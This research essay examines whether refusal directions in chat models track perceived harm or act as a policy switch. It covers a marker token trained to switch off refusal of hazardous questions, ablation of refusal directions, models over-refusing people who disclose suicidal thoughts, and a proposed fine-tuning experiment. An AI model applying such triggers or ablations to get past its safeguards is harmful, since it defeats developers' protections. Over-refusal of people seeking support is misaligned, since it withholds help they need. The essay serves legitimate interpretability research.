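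The causal evidence is weaker than the random assignment suggests, because the 0.54 is a correlation with the accuracy each model retained, not with the level it was assigned. Some runs may have damaged the model's knowledge of biology more than others, making it both less accurate and less able to tell hazardous questions from benign ones. In a version with longer written answers, the correlation was 0.68 with retained accuracy and 0.52 with the assigned level. The 0.52 is better causal evidence, but it comes from only 15 runs and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

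A model could also recognize that a question about making a bacterium more dangerous is hazardous without being able to answer it, or be able to answer it without representing it as hazardous. Better knowledge could make a switch's topic detector more precise. The experiment measured refusals, not the refusal direction, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. Its results fit the readout hypothesis but are only indirect evidence for it.

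The marker had no meaning before training, so it is a cue unrelated to harm. In one test, the model refused 86% of hazardous questions without the marker and none of the same questions with it. Training can therefore make refusal depend on an arbitrary token, at least when developers design it to. The model might still compute harm normally, with the marker affecting only whether it acts on the result, much as a persona seems to in Llama.

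### Changing how a model should respond

*Risk and Refusal* describes an experiment that changed models' instructions instead of their knowledge. Chat models sometimes refuse to engage with people who say they are having suicidal thoughts, although these people are usually looking for support, not help with something harmful. The researchers gave eight models such messages, with or without a label identifying suicidal content and with or without a response protocol written with clinicians.

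They found refusal directions using general harmful and harmless requests, leaving out any about suicide or self-harm. The directions still predicted which of the messages Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B would refuse, and ablating them nearly eliminated explicit refusals. The protocol lowered the projection onto these directions by about 2–4 standard deviations in Phi and 0.9–2.8 in Llama.

To check whether this fall mattered, the researchers subtracted the same amount from the projection without the protocol, and added it back with the protocol. These are the results on Reddit posts, from samples that included every post the model had originally refused:

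| | Phi-4-mini refusals | Llama-3.1-8B refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No protocol | 35.3% | 34.0% |
| No protocol, projection lowered | 15.2% | 14.9% |
| Protocol | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Protocol, projection restored | 10.5% | 0.5% |

In Phi, the shift along the refusal direction explains part of the protocol's effect. The Llama result is less convincing, because random shifts of the same size reduced refusals about as much, and restoring the projection didn't bring back any refusals.

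#### Perceived risk or policy?

The protocol could have lowered the projection by making the models represent the messages as less harmful, which is what we would expect if the direction is a readout of harm. It could also have changed how the models respond to messages they still represent as risky. In that case the projection would have changed while represented harm stayed the same, which would count against a pure readout.

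The models' responses seem to support a change of policy. Phi mentioned the risk of suicide or self-harm in 49.8% of its responses to the Reddit posts without the protocol and in 100% with it. But the protocol instructs models to acknowledge what the person has disclosed, so the increase may show only that Phi followed instructions.

The labels are more informative because they describe the message without explaining how to respond. On the full set of Reddit posts, adding labels alone reduced Llama's refusals from 12.9% to 1.2%. If refusal depended only on how much danger the model detected, labels confirming suicidal content should have increased it. However, the labels may have made it clearer that the person was describing distress, not requesting something harmful. In that case, a readout of "the user is asking me for something harmful" should fall, so the result would be evidence only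 against a readout of danger in general.

Ablating the refusal direction also reduced how often the models mentioned the risk, from 49.8% to 38.4% in Phi and from 73.7% to 52.6% in Llama. This could mean that later layers use the direction as information about risk, which would partially pass the use test. A simpler explanation is that refusals of these messages often mention suicide or self-harm, so removing refusals also reduced the mentions.

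Measuring a separate harm direction with and without the protocol would help distinguish perceived risk from policy. If the harm and refusal projections both fell, researchers could restore the harm projection and see whether refusal returned. If only the refusal projection fell, the protocol probably changed the policy. Researchers could also ask the models whether answering each message would cause harm, using the same protocol in both conditions.

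### Teaching a model that something is harmful

A more direct test of belief would be to teach a model a new fact about harm and leave the request unchanged. Lee and colleagues mention a method that could do this, synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on artificial documents that treat a chosen fact as true. They summarize Slocum and colleagues (2025) as finding that this can make models deeply believe new facts, which stating the facts in a prompt does not do.

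The experiment could use two invented substances, lorvane and dremite, so that the model has no earlier beliefs about them:

1. Find the harm and refusal directions in a chat model.
2. Write documents in which lorvane is a poison and dremite is its antidote. Make a second set with the names swapped. Neither set should contain any requests or refusals.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set, and check that the original directions still work in both copies.
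4. Ask both copies for a recipe that hides the taste of lorvane from a dinner guest, and then for the same recipe with dremite.
5. Measure the refusal projection, whether the model refuses, and whether it judges that the request could cause harm.

Making one substance the antidote controls for alarming words. Both names appear near words such as "poison" and "death", so a switch that responds to those associations should respond similarly to both names. Swapping the names controls for any effect of the names themselves.

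If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the refusal projections in the two copies, and $L$ and $D$ are the requests about lorvane and dremite, the effect of believing that a substance is poisonous is

$$\frac{[R_1(L) - R_1(D)] + [R_2(D) - R_2(L)]}{2}$$

For example, the results might be:

| | Lorvane request | Dremite request |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1, lorvane is the poison | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Copy 2, dremite is the poison | 1.2 | 2.0 |

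The effect of the belief is then (1.6 + 0.8)/2 = 1.2. Lorvane averages 1.9 across the two copies and dremite 1.5, so the name "lorvane" raises the projection by 0.4 regardless of the belief. A pure readout would show only the effect of the belief, while a switch keyed to words might show an effect of the name but none of the belief.

A positive result could still occur if the direction only detects poisons as a topic. To rule this out, researchers could ask the model how to store each substance safely away from children. If the direction tracks harm, the belief that lorvane is a poison should raise the refusal projection for the recipe request but not for the storage question. Researchers could then ablate the harm direction while the model reads the recipe request. If the belief no longer raises the refusal projection, its effect probably depended on the model's representation of harm.

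A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to repeat the fact without using it. Asking the model what to do if someone swallows lorvane would show whether it can apply the fact. If it gives the right advice and judges the recipe harmful, but the refusal projection doesn't change, the direction has failed the belief test.
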